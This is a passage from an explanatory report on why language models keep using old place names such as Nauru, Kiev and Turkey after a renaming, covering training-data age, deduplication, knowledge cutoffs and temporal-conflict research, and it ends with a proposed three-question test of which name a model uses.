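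Other governments adopted the new name quickly. By 3 August the foreign ministries of Australia and New Zealand, and the American and Chinese embassies in the region, were using Naoero on their websites, ABC News reported. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Republic of Naoero* (2026), a page of travel advice updated on 6 August, uses the new name throughout. The UN's website also used it, but the UN Statistics Division's list still used Nauru that month. UN lists had been similarly inconsistent about Türkiye in 2022.

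Naoero's new international code, NRO, has spread more slowly than its name. In September 2026 WHO, the UN's health agency, listed the country as Naoero but with the old code, NRU. WIPO (2026), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, adopted Naoero in English, French and Spanish on 2 September and left the two-letter code as NR. A model that gives NRU may therefore be right for the user's database, even though the government has announced NRO.

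### Why Naoero is a useful test for models

Current models were trained on years of text containing the names Türkiye, North Macedonia, Eswatini and Czechia. A model that writes Swaziland may have learned the name Eswatini without using it. But a model whose training text ends in 2025 cannot have learned of the change to Naoero.

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on exactly when its training text ends. A model with text up to the end of June 2026 could have learned of parliament's vote and the planned referendum, but not that the government would drop the referendum. If a user asked it about the country's name in December, it might say that voters still had to approve the change. That answer would be wrong, even though it matched the reports the model had learned from.

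Dates on web pages can mislead in the other direction. The advisory on the State Department's travel page *Naoero* (2024) is dated 2 December 2024, but the page calls the country the Republic of Naoero. The department must have changed the name later without changing the date. Anyone who used the page to work out when a model could first have learned the new name would get a date more than a year too early.

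Some web pages also confidently deny that the change happened. Media Azi's *Nauru Name Change* (2026) states that there was no legislation to rename the country as of 5 August 2026, although captions on the same page report that parliament had approved the change. Media Azi's *Is Nauru Changing Its Name?* (2026) advises readers to treat social media posts about a new name as misinformation. Both pages look machine-written to attract search traffic, but it isn't certain that a language model wrote them. If one did, the pages may be repeating an outdated model's answer on the web, where a search tool could retrieve it or a developer could collect it for training.

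Tests of a model on Naoero should check the country's name, the word for its people and the code separately. A model might learn to write Naoero from news headlines but still call the inhabitants Nauruans, because there are few longer articles from which it could learn dei-Naoero.

### How far the names have spread in ordinary English

Eswatini and North Macedonia are the most widely adopted of the five names, at least in edited writing. Czechia and the Czech Republic are both common. Türkiye is usual in diplomacy and international sport, but much less so in the press. It is too early to judge how widely Naoero will be used, though governments adopted it within weeks.

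A country's size does not seem to explain these differences, even though fewer English speakers may be attached to the old names of small countries. Cabo Verde, an Atlantic archipelago, asked the UN in 2013 to stop translating its name as Cape Verde, and its government was still promoting the name when the national team reached the knockout stage of the 2026 World Cup. Côte d'Ivoire made a similar request in 1985, and AP reports that not all English speakers have adopted the name even now.

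The kind of request probably matters more. Côte d'Ivoire, Cabo Verde and Türkiye all asked English speakers to replace an English form with one from another language. North Macedonia and Eswatini changed the name itself, so an editor who kept the old one would have been using the wrong name. Kyiv is an exception, since Ukraine asked only for a different spelling, but the campaign, the American board's decision and the war all helped it gain acceptance. Naoero could follow either pattern, because its government asked for the local form, as Turkey's did, but also changed the name in its constitution.

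Newspapers can also use a newer name than their government does. American newspapers commonly write Myanmar, while the State Department was still writing Burma in 2023, according to CJR. A model's training text can therefore contain carefully edited sources that disagree about a country's name, and the official sources do not always use the newer one.

| Place | Kind of change | Main date | Is the old name still accepted for the present-day place? | English-language news coverage (rough estimate) |
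|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | New spelling, based on Ukrainian instead of Russian | Official spelling 1995; most large English-language outlets 2019–20 | Rarely in English; often in German and Dutch | Very high since February 2022 |
| Türkiye | Turkish name in place of the English one | Memorandum December 2021; UN June 2022 | Yes, by AP and the U.S. Board on Geographic Names | High |
| North Macedonia | New name by treaty | 12 February 2019 | Not officially; some people still say Macedonia | Moderate, with a peak in 2018–19 |
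| Eswatini | New name by royal declaration | 19 April 2018 | No, except when explaining the change or writing about the past | Low |
| Czechia | Short name added to the formal one | 2 May 2016 | Yes, the Czech Republic is still the formal name | Moderate |
| Naoero | Local form of the name, adopted in the constitution | Certified 13 May 2026; announced late July 2026 | Not by the government; some lists had not caught up in August 2026 | Very low, apart from the renaming itself |

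## Why training text favours the older name

A renaming changes what people write from then on, but a language model also learns from what they wrote before. Much of that older text stays online unchanged, like the articles Het Parool published before it started using the name "Kyiv".

### Old text in new web crawls

Many developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It adds a snapshot of two to three billion web addresses about once a month, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026). A snapshot's date is when the crawler fetched the pages, not when people wrote them, so a 2012 article that is still online can appear in a 2026 snapshot with its 2012 spellings.

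*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of the text in C4, a widely used collection that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. The study looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved the pages at a million of C4's addresses. About 92 per cent of the pages seemed to date from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail went back 10 to 20 years before the snapshot. Some pages are probably older than these dates suggest, because the Internet Archive can take months to save a new page. All of the text predates AP's switch to Kyiv in August 2019. Better estimates are difficult because only about 17 per cent of crawled pages have a last-modified date, according to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024).

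Later snapshots mostly return to the same addresses. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 snapshots they used were new. The rest were revisits to pages that may or may not have changed. When they trained six existing models further on these snapshots, five also got better at questions about events from before their original cutoff. They attribute this mainly to old pages in the new data. Paris and colleagues fitted a model in which about 40 per cent of domains recur in every snapshot from 2020 to 2025. These sites may update their pages, but the crawler will also keep collecting any they leave unchanged.

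New pages contain old names too, because writers quote older documents, cite books by their original titles and mention dishes such as chicken Kiev. In 2017 a contributor to the time-zone mailing list counted 31 uses of Kiev in the Oxford English Dictionary, several of them for food, and none of Kyiv. Wollman (2017) replied that the dictionary leaves out proper names unless they have developed some other sense, so the count shows little about how people spelled the city's name.

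Wikipedia's guidelines ask editors to mention a place's former names, normally near the start of the article. Holzmann and Risse (2017), in *Insights into Entity Name Evolution on Wikipedia*, checked 918 dated name changes, nearly all of places, and found both names and the year in the relevant articles for 62 per cent. In about two fifths of those cases, a single sentence contained all three. Such sentences repeat the old name, but they probably help a model more than they hurt it, because they also show which name is newer.

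Some of the text most likely to use a new name is missing from training text. In *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, monthly volume drops noticeably from about mid-2023, possibly because more publishers now block the crawler. This could favour either Kyiv or Kiev, because a newspaper that blocks the crawler withholds its old articles as well as its new ones. It is more likely to favour Nauru over Naoero, since most of the text that uses the new name is recent news.

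### The effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. This date can differ between sources.

The researchers measured the match with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

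A model's perplexity on a text is 1 if it gives every correct token a probability of one, and higher if its predictions are worse. Perplexity tends to be lower on text that was in the model's training data, especially if the text appeared there many times. If a model has lower perplexity on the 2019 version of an article than on the 2023 version, its training data probably contained more text like the 2019 version.

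"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" uses monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measures each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For every month it discards the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the scores and averages the rest, then rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is often shallow, so the paper recommends treating it as a range of dates. It also tests 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

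The news articles gave the expected result. Perplexity rose in early 2020, which is about when the tested models' web data ended. The results for Wikipedia were less tidy:

| Models | Copy of Wikipedia that the developers added | Version the model matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
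| OLMo | March 2023 | Early 2020 |
| FalconRW | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's best match was nearly four years older than the copy of Wikipedia its developers had added. The LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights all matched about the same date, as expected of models trained on the same text. The later Llama 2 also matched a much earlier version of Wikipedia than its stated cutoff would suggest, and in a separate test its answers were mostly current as of 2019.

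To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text and searched it for passages resembling each Wikipedia article. They compared each passage with all the monthly versions of the article and assigned it to the closest one if no more than a fifth of the characters would have to change. In RedPajama's training data, over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from web crawls, and the most common versions were from around mid-2019, the same time as the model's best match.

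The study did not test place names, and a model could match Wikipedia's 2019 text best and still have learned a name from 2022. But Wikipedia's article on the Ukrainian capital was titled Kiev until September 2020, so if that article followed the general pattern, most copies of it in RedPajama's data have the old title.

This also explains why news and Wikipedia gave different results. A news article normally has one version, which a crawl either includes or misses. An encyclopedia article has hundreds, and a model trained on the latest one may already have been trained on many copies of earlier ones.

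### Why deduplication leaves old copies in

Developers usually remove repeated text before training. Cheng and colleagues found that this deduplication missed many copies, often because of trivial differences. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia but not the sites that copy its articles. Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty survived because their reference numbers differed by one. In C4, two copies of the article on the actor Natalie Portman differed only in their spacing. RedPajama even had exact copies, including ten of the article on the comedian Adam Sandler.

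More thorough deduplication would not necessarily help. The Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A second version of Pythia, trained on deduplicated text, matched an earlier Wikipedia than the first version did, because it lacked the extra copies that had kept the first more up to date.

Developers also have good reasons to leave duplicates in. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a large English collection from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest, which deleted up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with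 more advertisements and keyword lists. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately and kept 20 trillion tokens, so a page found in fifty snapshots can appear fifty times in the final collection.

Deduplication can also delete a corrected page and keep the uncorrected one. FineWeb's method is designed to catch pages that are at least 75 per cent similar, measured by their runs of five consecutive words, and it keeps one page from each group at random. Suppose a 500-word page mentions Kiev five times in well-separated places, and another site republishes it with Kyiv instead. Each change affects five runs, so 25 of the 496 runs differ and the two pages are about 90 per cent similar. If both pages were in the same snapshot, FineWeb's method would almost certainly treat them as duplicates, and it would be as likely to keep the Kiev version as the Kyiv one.

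For other languages, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) removed duplicates across all snapshots but recorded how many copies each page had. It then used that number and a measure of quality to decide how often to repeat the page in training. This improved the models, but it can give extra weight to an old page that many sites have copied.

Developers who update a model may also deliberately put old text back into its training data. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes experiments with 114 months of Common Crawl. Models trained only on new snapshots got considerably worse at predicting older ones, and mixing in older text was essential to prevent this. The paper adds that forgetting old text is not always harmful, and some forgetting may be useful when a country has changed its name.

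### Evidence from newer models

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The models best matched versions from 37 to 63 months before the end of their training data in December 2023.

A test based on grammar gave much later dates. The researchers gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely counts as the model's current year. Across 13 models, this estimate was off by only about ten months on average. The smaller OLMo 2 model best matched the Wikipedia of October 2018, but its switch to present and future forms came at 2023.

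So a model can learn roughly what year it is from its training text and still give older facts. The researchers also asked the OLMo 2 models about things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Olympics or the German chancellor. Before post-training, the models gave the current answer 4 per cent of the time and a real but older one 81 per cent of the time. This test is closer to the problem of place names, because the old name was also once correct. The models were small by 2026 standards, so the 81 per cent figure is not a good guide to current chatbots.

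Other tests compare what models know with their developers' stated cutoffs. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial facts, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ends in September 2023, and lists the model's declared cutoff as July 2024.

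But not every model shows this gap. *FinCutBench* (2026), another test of financial knowledge, found that the measured dates for Claude and Gemini models closely matched the official ones. For Gemini, both were March 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date was February 2025, which Anthropic gives as its reliable knowledge cutoff, although its training data runs to July 2025. OpenAI's stated dates for its Sol and Astra models were, if anything, too early. This is fairly strong evidence that the best recent models' knowledge no longer lags years behind their stated cutoffs, at least in finance.

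I wouldn't expect this to carry over fully to names.

Türkiye and Turkey can fill the same place in a sentence, whereas a company's revenue for one quarter does not replace its revenue for the quarter before. A model may have learned about the renaming and still assign the old name a higher probability.

Models also tend to do better on older facts. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French quiz questions and found that they scored highest on historical and timeless questions and lower on questions about recent decades. The paper suggests that stable sources such as encyclopedias repeat older facts more often.

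### The new name's share of mentions

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Let $n_t$ be the number of mentions of a place in training text from year $t$, and $a_t$ the share of those mentions that use the new name. The new name's share of all mentions is

$$S = \frac{\sum_t n_t \, a_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

Take an invented city that gets 100 mentions a year for ten years, 5 per cent of them with the new name. For the next three years it still gets 100 mentions a year, but 60 per cent use the new name. In the last year a war or some other major event brings 1,000 mentions, 90 per cent of them with the new name. Then

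$$S = \frac{10 \times 100 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 100 \times 0.6 + 1000 \times 0.9}{1000 + 300 + 1000} = \frac{1130}{2300} \approx 49\%$$

Nearly all writers have switched by the end, but the old name still has a slight majority. Two changes to the example make the new name's share much smaller:

| Case | All mentions | Mentions with the new name | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mentions in the last year | 2,300 | 1,130 | 49% |
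| Only 100 mentions in the last year | 1,400 | 320 | 23% |
| 1,000 mentions in the last year, but two copies of everything from the first ten years | 3,300 | 1,180 | 36% |

Without the surge, the new name would need eleven years at 90 per cent to pass one half. Kyiv had such a surge in 2022, while Eswatini has had little news coverage since its renaming. Even if every writer had switched to Eswatini at once, a collection that covered the country evenly from 2000 onwards would contain more uses of Swaziland until about 2036. Real collections usually have more text from recent years, which would make that date earlier.

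$S$ is informative because frequency strongly affects what models learn. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text, and that this pattern emerged early in training. But $S$ only approximates how often a model will write the new name, for several reasons.

Most importantly, $S$ averages over all contexts, while a model predicts a name from the words around it. Counts predict the model's answer better when they come from the same context as the question. In OLMo 2's training text, van Adrichem and colleagues found that counts of verb tenses after the exact words "In [year] there" matched the model's probabilities more closely than counts from all sentences containing the year and the verb. A date in the question can also favour the newer answer, whatever $S$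 is, as Hossain and colleagues found in all four models they tested.

Developers also filter out some pages, repeat others and often save their best text for the end of training. OLMo 2's pretraining finished with a smaller, more carefully selected collection, and the year at which the 7-billion-weight model changed tense moved from 2022 to 2024. Post-training can have an even larger effect. When asked for the current year, OLMo 2 gave various answers between about 2011 and 2016 before post-training and consistently answered 2023 afterwards. A few thousand examples with the new name, placed late in training, might therefore matter more than their share of the total suggests.

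If a model's probabilities matched $S$ exactly and it always chose the more likely name, a small change in $S$ across one half would reverse all its answers.

### Old names in software

Software can keep an old name in use long after newspapers have dropped it. Programs refer to Kyiv's time zone by a fixed identifier, which was Europe/Kiev until 2022.

People kept asking for Europe/Kyiv after the time zone database's maintainer had agreed to it, because the released version still had the old identifier, as Ewell (2022) explained on the mailing list at the end of May. Eggert's August release, version 2022b, added the new identifier, but it did not reach all devices at once. According to Android's *TZDB 2022b introduces Europe/Kyiv*, the new version required changes to ICU, a library Android uses for dates and languages, and these weren't ready. Android had to deliver Chile's new clock-change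 date by 3 September, so its developers prepared a smaller update without Europe/Kyiv.

Lane (2022) noted in *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2022f* that the database program PostgreSQL adopted the identifier Europe/Kyiv in November 2022 and kept Europe/Kiev as a link to it. Old code that uses Europe/Kiev therefore still works. Much of that code is public, as are manuals and copied lists of time zones, and developers train models on this material.

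A model may be right to write Europe/Kiev in a program, because the old identifier works on most systems, whereas Europe/Kyiv would fail on a computer whose time zone data predates release 2022b. It is unclear whether the old identifier's presence in training text also makes a model more likely to write Kiev in ordinary prose. Any effect is probably small, because "Europe/" and the surrounding code are strong cues that the name is part of an identifier.

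### Spelling variants and tokens

When a new name has several spellings, such as Türkiye and Turkiye, its probability is split among them, which further favours the older name. The way a model divides words into tokens can add to this effect.

Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before pretraining, mostly by choosing common strings. A familiar English word such as Turkey is likely to have its own token, while Türkiye may need two or more. The number depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides the text. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues compared tokenizers by their average number of tokens per word in nine languages, including Turkish. A tokenizer that suits Turkish might well have a single token for Türkiye.

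Splitting a name into extra tokens lowers its probability only slightly if the name is common in the training text. Suppose the first piece of Türkiye has a probability of 0.30 and the rest follows it with a probability of 0.98. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.29. If Naoero is rare in the training text, the model may give its later pieces lower probabilities. With invented probabilities of 0.30, 0.6 and 0.7 for three pieces, the whole name has a probability of about 0.13.

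Differences in token count can distort tests that compare the probabilities of whole names or sentences. Van Adrichem and colleagues left "will be" out of a comparison with "is" and "was" because its extra token would have lowered the sentence's total probability. A fair test of Turkey against Türkiye has to allow for this effect or use the name the model produces when it writes an answer.

The spellings also make $S$ hard to calculate. Turkey is a bird as well as a country, and capital letters do not reliably separate the two because recipes and headlines capitalize the bird too. A simple count therefore overstates how common the old name is. Counting Türkiye can overstate the new name's use in English, because most uses in a multilingual collection may be ordinary Turkish.

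## Whether the new name is missing from the model or only less preferred

A language model that writes an old place name may never have learned the new one, or it may have learned it and still give the old one a higher probability. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the correction differs. If the model never learned the new name, more training or the prompt has to supply it. If it did learn the name, a small change in the question may be enough to make the model use it.

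The most relevant experiments use office-holders, recurring events and trivia, so they apply to place names only in part.

### Parametric temporal conflict

Hossain and colleagues use the term "parametric temporal conflict" for a model that has learned both an old fact and its replacement but favours the old one by default. "Parametric" refers to the model's weights, also called parameters. Let $q$ be a question, $c$ a phrase that gives a date, $a_{\text{old}}$ the outdated answer and $a_{\text{new}}$ the newer one. The model has a conflict if

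$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q)$$

and

$$P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

For example, François Hollande replaced Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France in May 2012. A model has a conflict about this if Sarkozy is the more probable answer to "Who is the head of state of France?" but Hollande is much more probable when the question begins "As of 2013". The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the researchers counted any lead for the newer answer.

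The study tested 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Automatic checks ensured that the old holder had served at least 180 days and that the new one took over within about 60 days. The researchers also drew 200 records to be checked by hand, but that work was unfinished when they published.

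A model might favour the old answer because it has never learned the new one. To exclude such cases, the researchers kept a record only if the model gave the newer answer an average probability of at least about 5 per cent per token when the question included a date. This is a fairly lenient test, since later parts of a person's name are often easy to predict from the first part. It still removed most records for the two Qwen models.

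| Model | Old answer more probable without a date | Records kept by the filter | Conflicts among kept records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Llama favoured the old answer in 54 per cent of all records, but only 7.3 per cent met both conditions for a conflict. Adding a date raised the share of records in which Llama favoured the newer answer from 46.0 to 50.5 per cent. For the smaller Qwen, the share rose only from 47.0 to 47.5 per cent. Guessing between two names would give 50 per cent. The models probably knew little about many of these people, who included local officials and football coaches.

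Conflicts were more common for better-known offices. In Llama, 23.5 per cent of all records for heads of state had a conflict, about three times the rate for the offices that made up most of the records. There were only 183 such records, but they are probably the closest comparison for country names, because news reports and encyclopedias mention both so often. The researchers warn that these rates do not estimate how often users meet the problem, since the records are not a sample of users' questions.

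The four models also rarely had conflicts about the same facts. At least one model had a conflict in 1,287 records, but all four did in only six. A test of one model on Eswatini may therefore be weak evidence about another model, even one of similar size.

### How well a date brings out the newer answer

In a further experiment on the conflict cases, the researchers put a short date such as "In 2021:" before the question. This made the newer answer more probable in 61 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers had selected these cases because another dated wording, "As of", had already worked, so the experiment mainly tested whether a second wording worked too and does not show that a date corrects most outdated answers.

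Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" without a date worked in only 15 to 42 per cent of cases. Including a date seems to have helped more. But these were base models, which have had no post-training and are poor at following instructions, so a chatbot might do better with the same request.

The researchers then used activation patching to see where in the model the date took effect. Each layer of a model passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. The researchers ran each question with and without a date, copied the last token's activations at one layer from the dated run into the undated run, and let the undated run continue. At the most effective layer, this switched the model from the old answer to the newer one in 72 to 85 per cent of cases. Copying from roughly the first 60 per cent of the layers had almost no effect.

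This shows by what point in the network the date has changed the answer, but not where the model stores the newer fact. The copied activations came from runs that favoured the newer answer, and activations near the end of the network largely determine the next token, so a high rate of switching is not surprising in Llama, where the most effective layer was the last one.

Another experiment suggests that many of the preferences were slight. The researchers calculated the average change that a date made to the activations. Adding this change to the undated runs switched 29 to 62 per cent of answers, but a random change of the same size still switched 18 to 31 per cent. The model probably preferred some old answers so slightly that almost any disturbance could reverse them.

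All these figures compare the probabilities of two given answers, and a model that gives the newer name a higher probability may still not write it. When the researchers let the models write freely, the models named the newer office-holder in only 1 to 15 per cent of conflict cases with the short date. They often gave a description instead, for example that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the president. Chatbots should do better, because post-training teaches them to answer questions.

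### Evidence from other kinds of question

Larger models also fail to produce facts that they have learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model could supply it after reading the passage that preceded it in the original article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but when they had to answer ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed on 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had learned but could not give directly.

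The gap was wider for obscure facts. The leading models had learned nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 percentage points lower. This might apply to Eswatini, which gets little news coverage. However, the study used only facts that do not change over time, so no older answer competed with the right one.

Calderon and colleagues found that when a question reversed the order of the original text, models that could not produce the answer could often recognize it in a multiple-choice list. A model might therefore have learned that Eswatini was formerly Swaziland but fail when asked what Swaziland is now called.

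Post-training can replace an outdated answer with no answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked 18 questions about things that change regularly, each worded three ways. The base models, which mostly gave older answers, made something up 15 per cent of the time and never declined to answer. After training on sample answers, the models declined 54 per cent of the questions and made up answers to only 5 per cent. The reported share of current answers rose from 4 to 25 per cent, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 25 per cent is a share of all the questions or only of those the models answered.

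These questions had no dated version, so the older answers could reflect either missing knowledge or a preference. Chatbots are also much less likely to decline over place names. One may say it does not know who won the latest Nobel Prize, but it will not normally decline to write about tourism in Turkey because the country's name might have changed.

### Whether a model can detect its own outdated answers

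Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for signs inside a model that a fact had changed since its training. They tested six post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights on 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. For each model they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a score from the model's activations.

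The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on internal signs of whether an answer was correct, averaged at most 0.57.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was outdated. They were less confident in outdated answers on average, but about 31 per cent of those answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer. Repeating the question does not help much either, since a model can give the same outdated answer each time.

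It is unclear what the probes detected. A model cannot have learned about a change that happened after its training text ended, but its activations might contain clues that a change is likely, such as how long someone has held a job. The researchers also asked pairs of models the same questions about offices that had changed hands between their cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in about 98 to nearly 100 per cent of comparisons. The questions alone cannot explain this, but each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so some of the difference could come from the probes.

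Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to find conflicts between two facts that a model had learned, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.66. The two results are compatible because the probes had different tasks. Elbadry and colleagues looked for facts that had changed after the training cutoff, as Naoero's name had for a model trained on text up to 2025. The same model would have been trained on more than three years of text containing the name Türkiye, so a detector that works for Naoero might not work for Türkiye.

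A model can also have both problems at once. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's training cutoff in September 2022. The current coach was missing from its training text, and it also failed to give the most recent coach it could have learned about.

### What applies to place names

The main difference between office-holders and place names is that a former office-holder becomes a wrong answer on a known date, while an old name can remain acceptable. Sarkozy stopped being president of France in May 2012, but many careful publications still write Turkey instead of Türkiye, and no single date separates correct from incorrect use.

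"As of 2013" gives a model a strong reason to choose Hollande, because text about 2013 rarely calls Sarkozy the president, but "As of 2026" gives it much less reason to choose Türkiye, because AP and others still use Turkey. A model could therefore know that Türkiye is the official name and still write Turkey with or without a date. It would not meet the second condition in the definition of a conflict, so it would not count as having one.

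A model answering a question about a president has to recall a fact, but a model writing about Turkish exports mentions the country only in passing. Choosing the country's name may then be more like choosing a verb tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small model the current year in its system prompt, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version trained with such prompts gave the right year 94.6 per cent of the time when asked, but its choice between "was" and "is" matched the year only 1.7 per cent of the time. The task was unusually hard because most of the years were decades away from the end of the model's training text. Even so, a model that can state today's date may not adjust all of its wording to it.

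A question about a country usually contains one of its names, and the model may repeat that name. "What is the official name of Turkey?" is therefore a reasonable test of whether the model knows the new name, but a bad test of which name it uses by default. A fair test of the default has to identify the place without naming it.

The scoring method needs care as well. Hossain and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each answer so that long names would not be at a disadvantage, but this can overcorrect. Take the earlier example, in which the two pieces of Türkiye have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.98, and suppose that Turkey, as one token, has 0.50. The model will write Turkey about half the time and Türkiye about 29 per cent of the time. The averaged score for Türkiye is

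$$\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.98} \approx 0.54$$

which is higher than Turkey's 0.50. The test would report a preference for Türkiye in a model that usually writes Turkey. It is safer to let the model write and count the names.

### A three-question test

Three requests can separate most of these cases. For Türkiye they might be:

1. **Official name:** "What is the official name in English of the country whose capital is Ankara?"
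2. **Ordinary prose:** "Write a paragraph about tourism in the country whose capital is Ankara."
3. **Prose with a date:** "Write a paragraph about tourism in December 2026 in the country whose capital is Ankara."

The tester should make each request in a new conversation, because an answer that contains the official name would affect the next one. They should also turn off web search and check whether the system prompt gives a date or a preferred name. Repeating each request perhaps 20 times also helps, because the answers can vary.

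The scoring should allow for variant forms. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 of a model's trivia answers that an exact-match program marked right before further training and wrong afterwards. About 77 per cent of the apparent errors were only differences in format or length, and showing the model four examples recovered 90 per cent of the answers. A test of names should likewise accept "Turkiye" for "Türkiye". For Nauru, it should accept both "Naoero" and "Republic of Naoero", the long form given in Daily Sabah's *Nauru officially changes name to Republic of Naoero*.

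The table shows how to read the most common results.

| Official name | Ordinary prose | Prose with a date | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | The new name is missing or very hard to bring out |
| Old | Old | New | The model has learned the new name but needs a date to produce it |
| New | Old | New | The model knows the new name but does not use it by default |
| New | Old | Old | The model knows the official name but treats the old one as normal English |
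| New | New | New | The new name is the default |

A model that answers with the old name three times may still have learned the new one, since models can fail to recall facts they have learned. To check whether it has, a tester could let the model reason before answering, or give it the opening of a news report about the renaming and see whether it supplies the new name. If the new name still doesn't appear, the tester can also compare the date of the renaming with the model's training cutoff.

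The dates help with Naoero, because a model whose training text ended in 2025 can be expected to answer "Nauru" all three times, with or without a date in the question. It might still give "Naoero" if asked what the islanders call their country in their own language. The official-name question should not mention a change, because a hint of a recent renaming could lead the model to guess correctly. A tester who gets "Naoero" can ask when the name became official, to see whether the model has learned about the decision or only the local word.

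A model trained on text up to March 2026 could have learned about the proposal that President Adeang made in January. It should still use Nauru in ordinary prose, perhaps noting that a change is under discussion. Only models trained on a good deal of text from August 2026 or later are likely to show a real preference between two learned names. The first such models will probably give Naoero as the official name, use Nauru in most undated prose, and use Naoero more often when the request gives a date.

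Nearly all current models should give the new name, Türkiye, when asked for Turkey's official name. In ordinary English prose, they are more likely to use Turkey, though post-training could have changed this in some models. Adding a date to the prompt should have only a small effect, because both names are common in recent writing. If a date moved most answers from Turkey to Türkiye, that would suggest the model treats Turkey as outdated rather than as an accepted alternative.

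## Which names systems produce, and how the prompt and language change them

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of which names chatbots use for Kyiv, Türkiye or Eswatini. The closest evidence is a small 2022 check of translation engines and a large study of how models handle Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces.

Existing benchmarks are little help in measuring which place names models prefer. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge in many languages, ignores alternative names, while the similar X-FACTR accepts any recorded alias of the right answer. MLAMA's method would mark "Turkiye" wrong if the answer key had "Türkiye". X-FACTR's method would accept "Kiev" wherever the database lists it as an alias of Kyiv, so it could not detect a preference for the old name.

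### Translation engines in 2022

Intento, a company that gives businesses access to many machine translation engines, tested the most popular ones shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It chose the sentence "Russia attacked Ukraine, Kyiv under siege" so that no engine would have a historical reason to write Kiev. It translated the sentence into Ukrainian (Київ) and Russian (Киев), then had each engine translate both versions back into English.

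| Engine | From Ukrainian | From Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Kyiv | Kyiv |
| Amazon, ModernMT, PROMT | Kyiv | Kiev |
| All others tested | Kiev | Kiev |

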